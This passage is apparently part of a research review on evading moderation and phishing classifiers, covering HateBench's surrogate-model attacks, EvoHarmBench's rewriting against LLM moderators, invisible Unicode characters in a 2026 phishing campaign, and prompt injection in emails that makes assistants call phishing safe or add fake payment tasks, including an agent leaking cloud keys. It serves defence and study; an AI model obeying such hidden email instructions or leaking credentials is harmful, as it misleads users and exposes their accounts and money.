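|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
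| BERT retrained on altered tweets | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| BERT after a language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| BERT, averaged over rewritten versions | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Five detectors, averaged over rewritten versions | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

*Attack success rates, from Chai and colleagues.*

Retraining achieved little here, although it had repaired most of the damage in 2018. Having a language model clean the text once, an elaborate form of normalisation, helped the most. Averaging over several versions did slightly better than a single cleaning against three of the four attacks and slightly worse against the fourth, rephrasing.

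The complete system, ARHOCD, gives less weight to scores that vary widely and trains both the five detectors and the weighting on altered posts. Attacks on it succeeded 10.6% of the time with kinds of change included in its training and 13.2% of the time with the mixed changes, which were not included. The mixed changes succeeded 15.1% of the time against the best rival method, which Chai and colleagues had strengthened with similar components.

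ARHOCD's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the detector in detail. However, the test of the complete system used the same prepared set of tweets with mixed changes for every method, so the attacker did not adapt to ARHOCD in particular. Running the system on a large platform also takes a lot of computation, since a language model has to rewrite each post several times and five detectors have to score every version.

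Another option is to use a tool that looks for signs of tampering and sends suspicious posts to a human moderator. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) showed that an attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms in such tools. In tests on news and film reviews, this lowered the tools' accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points. The false alarms could also waste moderators' time.

### The closure of Perspective

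Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close on the 31st. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February and is not helping users move to another service.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat the attacks of 2017 and 2018. Even now, a repeat would test a different model, because Jigsaw often retrained Perspective without announcing it. When researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections to preserve some record.

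The reviewed alternatives to Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open model, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's intention. Anyone can download it, which gives an attacker white-box access. OpenAI's moderation service is free to query, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name.

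## Machine-written hate campaigns against moderation classifiers: HateBench

Hate-speech detectors learn mostly from posts that people wrote, but language models can now write hateful posts by the thousand. In 2022, bots running GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan, published 15,000 messages there in one day, about a tenth of the total. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite this case and ask whether detectors recognise hate speech written by a language model, and whether an attacker can automate a whole campaign against the detectors.

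### Recognising machine-written hate

Shen and colleagues collected 11,016 texts about 34 groups, defined by traits such as religion, ethnicity, gender and disability. The texts came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller models that anyone can download. Two researchers labelled each text using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are. A third settled disagreements. Removing 3,178 refusals left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts.

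HateBench tested eight detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and six downloadable models. The best was TweetHate, a downloadable model trained on 13 collections of tweets. Each score below is the average of a detector's F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Detector | All machine-written texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
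| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

*From Shen and colleagues.*

All eight detectors did better on the machine-written texts than on human-written comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Machine authorship alone therefore doesn't help hate speech evade detection, although the human comments were also more varied and came from a collection that was labelled separately.

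Shen and colleagues conclude from the GPT-4 results that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models. Their other figures suggest that most of the errors were false positives, and that Perspective mistook a lot of friendly swearing for hate. Of GPT-4's harmless texts, 53% contained swearing, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Together with the F1 scores and the number of texts in each class, these accuracy figures imply that Perspective detected about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts and 94% of GPT-3.5's.

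In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested the effect of swearing directly. When they masked the swear words in harmless sentences, Perspective and several language models classified far more of them correctly. Masking the swear words in hateful sentences reduced accuracy, especially sharply for Perspective. An abuser who avoids swearing may therefore get past such a detector without any other disguise. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained specifically for moderation, was less easily misled by the presence or absence of swearing.

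### Rewording each post against the detector

To answer the second question, Shen and colleagues used 120 of the hateful texts to attack Perspective, OpenAI Moderation and TweetHate. Their attacker is black-box and active, and sees both the detector's score and its decision.

In the direct campaign, a program measures how much each word contributes to the detector's score, then changes the most influential words one at a time until the detector labels the post harmless. Some versions replace words with synonyms and others misspell them. A simpler version uses a language model to paraphrase the whole post.

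| Target | Change | Attack success rate | Queries per post | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Synonyms | 96.6% | 329 | 37.9 |
| Perspective | Misspellings | 78.2% | 126 | 14.5 |
| Perspective | Paraphrase | 82.4% | 19 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Synonyms | 97.4% | 222 | 60.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Misspellings | 72.8% | 100 | 30.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Paraphrase | 93.9% | 11 | 3.2 |
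| TweetHate | Synonyms | 97.5% | 207 | 1.8 |
| TweetHate | Misspellings | 75.8% | 82 | 0.8 |
| TweetHate | Paraphrase | 83.3% | 17 | 0.1 |

*Three of the five attacks that Shen and colleagues tested.*

These rates include posts that passed because they were no longer hateful. The researchers read a sample of the altered posts and judged only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases to be as hateful as the originals. For the synonym attack, the figure was 73% to 93%. It made posts less hateful mainly when it replaced the targeted group's name, which it did often because group names strongly influence the detectors.

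Shen and colleagues therefore reran the synonym attack without letting it change group names. Its success rate against Perspective fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, but the share of altered posts that were still as hateful rose from 73.3% to 95.4%. If the small sample that the researchers read is representative, the restricted attack was more dangerous, because the share of posts that both evaded Perspective and stayed as hateful rose from about 71% to 81% (the product of the two rates).

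### Attacking a copy of the detector

Sending the target classifier hundreds of near-identical queries for each post is slow and conspicuous. In what Shen and colleagues call a stealthy campaign, the attacker first submits varied texts to the target and trains a surrogate model on its outputs, much as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's leaked scores. The program then rewords each post on the attacker's own computer, testing the changes on the surrogate, and submits only the finished version to the target.

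The surrogates were small language models that agreed with their targets on 93% to 96% of texts. The synonym attack evaded the surrogates almost every time, but far fewer of the altered posts also evaded the targets. With the better type of surrogate, 47.1% passed Perspective, 32.7% passed OpenAI Moderation and 49.6% passed TweetHate. Using the surrogate's gradients to choose the words raised these rates by only two to five percentage points.

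Even these rates may be somewhat higher than an attacker would achieve with newly written posts. The 120 posts came from the same collection as the surrogate's training texts, so the surrogate had probably trained on most of them.

Shen and colleagues report that the surrogate makes the attack 13 to 21 times faster and reduces the number of queries to one per post. The speed-up applies only to Perspective and OpenAI Moderation, and it falls to about sixfold for each post that gets through, because the surrogate attack succeeds less often. Against TweetHate, which an attacker can download anyway, the surrogate attack was slightly slower than the direct one.

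The figure of one query per post leaves out the queries needed to train the surrogate, about 5,800 in the main experiment. Against Perspective, the direct attack needs about 341 queries for each post that passes. With a trained surrogate, the attacker needs about two, because roughly half of the finished posts fail. The surrogate therefore reduces the total number of queries once a campaign reaches about 18 successful posts. For 1,000 successful posts, the totals are roughly 341,000 queries without a surrogate and 8,000 with one, including training.

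The surrogate also changes what the defender can observe. Shen and colleagues suggest watching for bursts of similar queries, which would expose the direct attack. For the stealthy campaign, they suggest focusing on the surrogate's training phase, since the defender cannot observe the later rewording. But the training texts are all different, so they may be harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic than 300 versions of one sentence.

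### The 2026 reproduction

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, adding three language models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and a small model from Mistral. They generated 16,524 texts, too many to label by hand, so they used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to label them. Its labels matched the human labels on 86.4% of the original texts, and most of its mistakes were harmless texts that it labelled hateful.

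The language models' output changed the most. GPT-4, which had produced 321 hateful texts for Shen and colleagues, now produced none, and neither did GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. GPT-3.5 produced fewer than half as many as before. The Mistral model produced 1,253, more than any other. Becker and colleagues used the original requests, which OpenAI had had time to block, so its models might still write hate speech in response to other requests. People can also generate hate speech without using hosted models. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, warns that people can modify downloadable models to produce antisemitic material without the companies that made them seeing it.

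On the original texts, most detectors scored about as well as before, and they again did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. Becker and colleagues extend this conclusion to GPT-5. But GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful texts in their collection, so the only errors a detector could make on its texts were false positives.

They then repeated both campaigns on the original 120 posts, on 120 others from the same collection, and on 120 from their new one.

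| Synonym attack | Original result | Same posts, 2026 | Other posts, 2026 | New collection, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Perspective | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Direct, OpenAI Moderation | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% |
| Direct, TweetHate | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| Surrogate, Perspective | 47.1% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| Surrogate, OpenAI Moderation | 32.7% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 40.2% |
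| Surrogate, TweetHate | 49.6% | 59.7% | 52.1% | 43.7% |

*Attack success rates from Shen and colleagues and Becker and colleagues. The 2026 columns use a newer version of OpenAI Moderation.*

The direct attack replicated closely. On the second set of posts, the success rates of the different direct attacks were about six percentage points lower on average. Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was too easy, because OpenAI Moderation already let six of its 120 posts through unaltered. But Shen and colleagues apparently left those six out, so they can't fully explain the difference. The published success rates for OpenAI Moderation correspond to whole numbers of posts out of 114. With samples this small, some of the difference may be chance.

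OpenAI's newer detector resisted most of the direct attacks slightly better. It improved most clearly against the synonym attack that leaves group names unchanged, whose success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%. The last column of the table provides little evidence about text from the most capable language models because, of the three added models, only the Mistral model wrote anything hateful.

The attack times changed much more than the success rates. Becker and colleagues kept to the limits for free accounts, which for Perspective meant one request a second. Rewording a post directly against Perspective then took an average of 321 seconds instead of 38. Tighter query limits make a surrogate more useful to an attacker. At one request a second, collecting 5,800 answers to train one takes a little over an hour and a half, and each later post takes only a few seconds.

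An attacker can also train the surrogate on less data. In the original study, success against TweetHate was 23.3% with 100 training texts, about 47% with 4,000, and 49.6% with the full set. Becker and colleagues tried six sizes between 100 and 7,282 texts and also found that more data generally helped. On the second set of posts, though, success against TweetHate dropped more sharply with small collections. Small collections worked especially badly against OpenAI's newer detector. A limit of a few hundred queries per account would therefore weaken the attack, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

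### Language models as moderators

Some platforms now use large language models as moderators in place of small classifiers. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) attacked seven such models in *EvoHarmBench*, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started from 5,002 Chinese posts that moderation on real platforms had missed and users had later reported. Another language model rewrote groups of similar posts, saw which versions the moderator had blocked, and revised its approach over 12 rounds. A rewritten post counted as a success only if it passed moderation and a language model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

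The average success rate was 80.3%. Abuse was the hardest of the five kinds of content to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5% on average and 46.8% against GPT-5.5. The others were pornography, gambling and fraud, advertising, and spam. People checked a sample of the posts that had passed and confirmed 83.8% of those the judge had counted as still harmful. Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so a moderator that blocked every post would have scored perfectly.

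The obvious defence is to train detectors on more data. Training on *ToxiGen* (2022), an earlier machine-written collection, improved two detectors on both machine-written and human-written posts. Extra training data has helped less against an attacker who adapts. When Jian and colleagues trained three smaller language models on real moderation data, the attack's success rate fell by three percentage points for one model and rose slightly for the other two.

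### What a platform can see besides the text

Automated campaigns already exist. The Jerusalem Post reports that a New York Times investigation found groups in China, Iran and Israel using open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. These were influence campaigns, however, and the report does not show that anyone used a classifier's scores to reword posts and evade detection.

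HateBench gives the detector only the text of one post and gives the attacker an immediate score. Both conditions are realistic for a small website that relies on a public scoring service such as Perspective. They don't fit a platform like Facebook, where several layers of checks and delayed responses give an attacker little usable feedback. The attacker would also need accounts to publish the finished posts.

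Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared account details with text as evidence for detecting bots, using 2,432 Twitter accounts. Katyal measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. For a detector that used profile descriptions and tweets, this chance fell from 84.2% to 78.5% after Katyal edited the bots' tweets to resemble human ones in their links, hashtags and capital letters. A detector that used the account's age, followers and similar details stayed at 98.1% because it doesn't use the tweets.

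The more useful finding is that account details worked well by themselves, but the data are from 2017 and 2018, before Twitter sold verification badges. Attackers can also buy old accounts. The account-based detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of genuine users, which is too many to justify automatic bans.

A platform can also look for patterns across many posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined a detector of machine-written messages with information about who posted, when and on what topic. This method recovered small artificial campaigns that Grimme had planted in real message streams. Rewording each post separately does not hide that many accounts are attacking the same group in the same week. X says it identified 200,000 bots while investigating inauthentic Chinese accounts, according to Moon (2026) in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*.

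HateBench also leaves out evidence from user reports. Attackers can't easily avoid reports by rewording a post, because the people it targets can report it if they still understand it well enough to be hurt. But reports come too late to protect the first people who read the post.

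## Invisible characters and hidden instructions in phishing email, 2026

In February 2026, a phishing campaign began sending millions of emails a day offering business loans and credit lines, a common pretext for fraud and password theft. Microsoft, which described the campaign on 3 September 2026, found that the sender had placed invisible characters inside financial words such as "funding". Unlike the rewording in HateBench, these changes were not visible to readers.

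### How an unseen character splits a word

Almost all software stores text using Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number, including some characters that don't appear on screen. One group of these, the Tags block, contains an invisible copy of each basic letter, digit and punctuation mark. Its original purpose was to label the language of a text, but that use is now largely obsolete.

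In 2025 the block became well known among AI security researchers, who used it to write sentences that people can't see but a language model can read. They call this *ASCII smuggling*, after ASCII, the old standard for basic English characters. The phishing campaign used only the invisible copy of the space. When this character sits between "fun" and "ding", the recipient sees "funding", but the filter receives eight characters instead of seven, so a search for "funding" finds no match.

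Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 2, and gives "funding" a weight of 1.4 and "loan" a weight of 1.1. An email with both words scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. If the sender splits "funding" with an invisible character, a filter that matches only whole words finds just "loan". The score falls to 1.1, and the email gets through. Early spammers split words with spaces and punctuation for the same reason, but recipients could see them.

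Neural filters usually divide text into *tokens*, which are common words and pieces of words from a fixed list. "Funding" may be a single token. With the invisible character inside it, the filter may instead receive "fun", a rare or unknown token, and "ding". The model has learned from many examples what "funding" suggests, but its training data contains few or no examples of the broken sequence. Splitting one word may barely change the score because the filter still uses the rest of the email. The sender therefore had reason to split the words that most strongly suggested a loan offer.

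None of this works if the filter removes invisible characters before it looks for words or tokens.

### The course of the campaign

Microsoft's researchers were originally looking for hidden instructions to AI assistants. They wrote a *signature*, a rule that picks out emails with a particular pattern, and its first version flagged every email that contained a character from the Tags block. This falsely flagged emails containing the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters. The Welsh flag, for example, is a plain flag followed by invisible letters that spell "gbwls". After the researchers excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless emails from security gateways, mailbox providers and other researchers who were testing or forwarding such text.

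| Date in 2026 | Emails that matched the signature |
|---|---|
| Sunday 8 February | About 21,000 |
| Monday 9 February | Over 1.3 million |
| Wednesday 11 February | Over 2.3 million |
| Thursday 26 February | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | About 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After Friday 15 May | A sharp drop, with a small remainder until mid-June |

*From Microsoft.*

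The two dates given for the peak, 11 and 26 February, probably don't conflict, although TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* treats them as if they do. The chart that gives 11 February covers only a week on either side of the campaign's start, so that date is probably just the peak for those two weeks. Microsoft's figures do conflict on a smaller point, since the chart's caption puts the level before 9 February in the low thousands.

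The volume fell sharply every weekend and recovered every Monday, which suggests that the sender used a scheduled bulk-mailing system. On 9 February the emails came from 148 domains with financial names made from a small set of words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The busiest domain accounted for 30,442 emails, about 2% of the day's total, so blocking any single domain would have stopped few of them.

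The sender relayed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service that replaces the links in each email with links to its own tracking domains. The emails therefore came from servers with a good reputation, and most of their links did not point directly to the sender's domains.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives an email the same verdict with or without the invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. But that verdict can still let the email through, and ActiveCampaign's infrastructure had relayed millions of these emails.

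The invisible characters appeared in one phase of a longer phishing campaign, which continued after the sender stopped using them. According to TNW, the campaign was sending AI-generated emails to applicants for US government-backed small business loans when the security company Fortra described it in September 2025.

### Whether the trick worked

The characters are strong evidence that the sender tried to evade filters, because they have no other obvious purpose in the middle of the word "funding". There is much less evidence that they helped. Microsoft reports that over 99% of the messages were flagged by layers that did not depend on detecting the characters, including sender and link reputation, authentication checks, brand impersonation detection, and machine learning classifiers.

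The evasion failed for most of the emails at Microsoft, but the figures don't prove TNW's general conclusion that it failed. If just under 1% of the emails on the peak day got past those layers, that would be up to 23,700 messages, though the signature for tag characters may have caught some of them. The figures also cover only Microsoft's own filters, and a provider with fewer layers might have done worse.

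Calculating an attack success rate would require comparing results for the same emails with and without the characters, which Microsoft did not publish. If the filters would have caught 99.9% of the unaltered emails but caught 99.5% of the altered ones, the characters would have increased the number of delivered emails fivefold, even though the filters still stopped almost everything. The campaign's earlier and later phases, which did not use the characters, could provide a rough comparison, although the sender changed other things too.

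The sender kept using the characters for 14 working weeks, perhaps because they seemed to help or perhaps because nobody bothered to change the template. ActiveCampaign's tracking links could have shown the sender which emails led to clicks, but Microsoft doesn't report whether the sender used this feedback, so the attack may have been passive or active. Either way, it required no knowledge of any particular filter.

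The trick also made the emails easier to identify. About 96% of the emails that matched the signature belonged to the campaign. A filter trained on such emails would learn to treat the character as a sign of spam. If it occurred in 2% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail, a naive Bayes filter would give it a weight of about 5.3, the natural logarithm of the ratio, 200. This would raise the score of the email in the example above from 1.1 to 6.4. Blocking every email with a tag character would still be too crude, because most of the matches before the campaign were harmless.

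### What earlier experiments measured

Spam filter developers knew about invisible characters well before 2026. Those working on SpamAssassin discussed them in 2018, after finding them in sextortion scams, which threaten to expose the victim's sexual secrets. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways to change what software receives without noticeably changing what people see:

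- *Invisible characters* add something to the text that the screen doesn't show.
- *Look-alike characters*, or homoglyphs, replace a letter with a similar one from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".
- *Reordering* uses control characters meant for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. The computer stores the letters in one order and displays them in another.
- *Deletion* adds a letter followed by a backspace character. The screen shows neither, but the model receives both.

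Boucher and colleagues ran a black-box attack on IBM's open-source toxicity classifier, using 250 toxic comments and making up to five changes to each. A program generated 32 random sets of changes, tested them on the model, and combined and improved them over up to ten rounds. Look-alike characters, reordering and deletion lowered the classifier's performance by up to 75%. In one example, deletion characters cut an insult's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%.

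Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters, the kind the 2026 campaign used, had no effect on the IBM classifier. They think it probably discarded the characters before it processed the text. But they tested more familiar invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, and software that removes those may still let tag characters through. Microsoft advises defenders to check whether their software does.

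Look-alike characters still work against some newer detectors. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them on a detector of machine-written text, not a spam filter. Replacing 5% of the characters got 13% of the texts past the detector, and replacing 20% got 41% past it. Replacing more than 20% did not increase that share.

A change that works in the laboratory may not survive delivery. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone over SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact. The reordering attack failed because the sending app corrupted the control character.

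Salman and colleagues also retrained spam detectors on altered messages. Retraining helped the detectors handle changes similar to those in the training messages, but it helped much less against look-alike characters left out of the training. A detector trained on visible misspellings may therefore still miss words containing Cyrillic look-alikes.

Salman and colleagues propose running several detectors that split text into tokens differently, and flagging a message if any of them does. An attacker then has to fool them all, but the false positives also add up. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate messages and their errors are independent, together they flag 4.9%. They therefore recommend stricter or looser voting rules depending on the kind of message, since wrongly blocking a bank's one-time code does more harm than letting an advertisement through.

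### An encoder that tolerates altered letters

Google changed how its filter reads words. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that replaces the usual list of tokens. The encoder takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then turns these 384 digits into 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained this network on pairs of spellings, with up to a quarter of a word's characters altered, so that a word and its misspellings would get similar numbers. RETVec has no "unknown word" marker because it can encode any character.

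One test compared the RETVec encoder with common alternatives in a small language model that sorted news articles by topic. Three attacks that changed characters succeeded an average of 44.8% of the time when the model used RETVec, compared with 67.8% and 71.3% with two widely used tokenisers.

The test on Google's spam filter was more relevant to email, although it did not separate disguised spam from other spam. With the false positive rate held at 0.80%, the version with RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the old version missed, which raised the share of spam caught by about half a percentage point. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

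Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. That figure is misleading on its own, because a filter that already catches nearly 99% of spam cannot catch 38% more. Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% reduction in the model's use of Google's specialised AI chips. The reduction in computing matters because a mail service has to run its filter on every message.

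### Cleaning the text or photographing it

Microsoft advises defenders to normalise text before any rule or model processes it. For the 2026 campaign, this means deleting tag characters so that the filter receives "funding" again. To handle the other changes in *Bad Characters*, the software has to replace look-alikes with their common counterparts, put reordered letters in the order the reader sees, and carry out any deletions.

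Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Deleting every tag character turns the Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag. Some zero-width characters affect spelling in Persian and several Indian scripts. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble Russian email. A filter can avoid damaging the message by cleaning a copy for analysis and delivering the original. To avoid misreading Russian, it can replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. It should also record what it removed, because an invisible character inside a word is useful evidence.

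Look-alike characters are the hardest to normalise because Unicode contains so many of them. Boucher and colleagues therefore suggest a more general defence: render the message as an image and read the text with optical character recognition (OCR). The filter then receives roughly what a person would see. Microsoft's email security service, Defender for Office 365, can do this.

Boucher and colleagues tested OCR with a translation model rather than a spam filter. OCR stopped all of the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the standard score for translation quality by 6.2%. A mail service that used OCR would also need more computing power for each message.

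Images are also useful for checking web pages. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025), commercial language models given a screenshot of a page identified the imitated brand 93% to 95% of the time. Adding the page's address or code did not reliably help, and the text in them sometimes misled the models. Screenshots also exclude any text that visitors can't see.

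For phishing detection, Ji and Kim gave the models each site's address, code and screenshot together. GPT-4.1 recognised 93.9% of 19,131 phishing sites. Two specialised detectors that compare pages with known brands recognised at most 43%. GPT-4.1 labelled only 2.9% of the 243 legitimate sites as phishing, but was undecided about another 22%. An operator would have to either let people visit such sites or have somebody check them.

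### When a language model is the detector

A conventional classifier only calculates a score from an email. A language model used as a detector receives the operator's instructions and the email together as text, and writes a verdict. If the email contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may treat it as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. A phisher might claim, for instance, that a supervisor has approved the email or that security software has already checked it.

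In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. The models classified 95%, 94% and 88% correctly. The researchers then took phishing emails that all three models had recognised and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English, which left 189 usable emails. They also inserted six kinds of false instruction, one at a time, to make 1,134 test emails. To test for false positives in other languages, they translated legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

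| Model | Phishing missed after rewriting | Phishing missed with an instruction inserted | Legitimate English emails flagged | Legitimate translated emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

*From Hasan and colleagues.*

The inserted instructions rarely worked and may have backfired. Hasan and colleagues appear to have inserted them into the rewritten emails. If so, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of those emails without an instruction and only 2.9% with one, possibly because a sentence saying that an email is safe made the model more likely to flag the email.

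Another test added a single instruction to 1,000 original phishing emails, and Grok-3 missed 12.3% of them. The model might have missed some of these without the instruction, and it had already misclassified 12% of the emails in the first test. The study's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 12.7%.

These attacks were passive, and a phisher who could test and revise many versions would probably do better, since that approach worked well against the language-model moderators in EvoHarmBench. The three models in the email test date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

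False positives were a more serious problem than inserted instructions. Even Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 2.4% would be too high for a busy mail service, and it was ten times as high for translated emails. These rates are uncertain because the test used only 170 legitimate emails per language. The test also did not cover the deliberate use of look-alike or invisible characters.

### Instructions meant for an email assistant

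An email assistant reads messages that the filter has already delivered. It may summarise an inbox, draft replies or act on the user's behalf. Hidden instructions to an assistant can therefore do harm even if they don't affect the filter.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. The email had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, which made it look like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. Its attachment was password-protected, which can prevent a scanner from examining the contents, but the email included the password so the recipient could open it.

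If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary, which might persuade the recipient to open it. In this example, the sender's reputation and the locked attachment helped the email get past the filter.

Barracuda described another email, an invoice with hidden text instructing the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. Phishers often hid such instructions in comments in the email's code, text styled to be invisible, encoded data or zero-width characters.

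Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims. But researchers have shown that such attacks can succeed. According to TNW, one team gave a phishing email to an AI agent called OpenClaw and got it to leak access keys for Amazon's cloud service.

The emails in the campaign Microsoft examined used invisible characters only to split words. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in its sample, so the campaign is not evidence of an attack on assistants. But deleting invisible characters from an email protects both filters and assistants, provided that both read the cleaned version.

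Cleaning can't remove an instruction written in ordinary visible text. Barracuda therefore also recommends that developers keep the contents of emails separate from the assistant's instructions, check the assistant's output and limit what it can do. It advises companies to require a person's approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, so that a false summary alone can't lead to a payment.

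## What attackers know, compared across the cases

Some attackers in the eight cases had a complete copy of the detector, while others may not have known there was a detector. The table below includes both what an attacker spends on a query and what they risk by sending it, such as losing an account.

| Case | Knowledge of the model | Feedback | Cost of a query | What the attacker could change | Evader |
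|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters, 2004–05 | Usually none beyond public word lists | None, or blocked/delivered | One test email | Words in the message | Researchers |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | None at first, then a trained copy | Exact scores, leaked in headers | One email, or nothing on the copy | Wording of the email | Researchers |
| Chrome, 2016–23 | Full, from the browser | Exact scores | Almost nothing, and Google can't see it | Text, code and appearance of the page | Researchers |
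| SpacePhish, 2022 | From a guess about two features to write access | None (exact scores in a later study) | No queries (about 30 in the later study) | The page, or the detector's own features | Researchers |
| Phishing in practice, 2022–24 | Unknown, probably guesses and shared tricks | Late and hard to interpret | A domain or account at risk | The page, the email, and who sees which page | Real attackers |
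| Perspective, 2017–18 | None | Exact scores, public by design | Nothing | Letters, spaces and added words | Researchers |
| HateBench, 2025 | None, or a trained copy | Exact scores and decisions | Nothing, but with rate limits | Words in the post | Researchers |
| Invisible characters, 2026 | None needed | Unknown, possibly clicks | One email among millions | Hidden characters, domains, mailing service | Real attacker |

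### Where the knowledge came from

When attackers had full knowledge of a deployed detector, it was because the company had distributed the model, as Google does with the one in Chrome. Other attackers got exact scores through an interface, which Proofpoint exposed by mistake and Perspective provides intentionally. Hiding a model gives little protection while its scores are visible, because an attacker can use them to train a surrogate model.

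The two cases with real attackers contain no evidence that anyone knew a model's weights or saw its scores. The phishers and the sender of the 2026 campaign used old or widely shared tricks. If they used any feedback, it was a fall in clicks or the loss of an account some days later.

Attackers with better information needed far fewer queries. They needed thousands when they saw only a detector's decisions, about 30 when they saw its scores, and none when they had Chrome's model. Differences between the detectors explain part of the gap.

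The table also overrepresents attacks by researchers, because researchers publish what they knew about the detector and criminals don't. The cases are therefore better evidence of what an attacker can find out than of how often criminals make the effort.

### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked them what a "third party", meaning anyone, could do with the participant's system.

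The most common answer, given by 32.8% of participants, was that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the model, its data or its outputs, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the result. A quarter of the participants did not answer all the relevant questions. The conditions for a white-box evasion attack existed in 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack.

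Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Number of queries | Participants who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

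*From Grosse and colleagues. The other 19.1% of participants did not answer.*

The researchers conclude that studies concentrate on a range of query counts that is rare in practice, because most systems allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than this suggests. By these figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible against about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 is possible against about 29%. An attack that needs only a handful could work against up to 15 percentage points more, which supports the researchers' call to study attacks with fewer than 100 queries.

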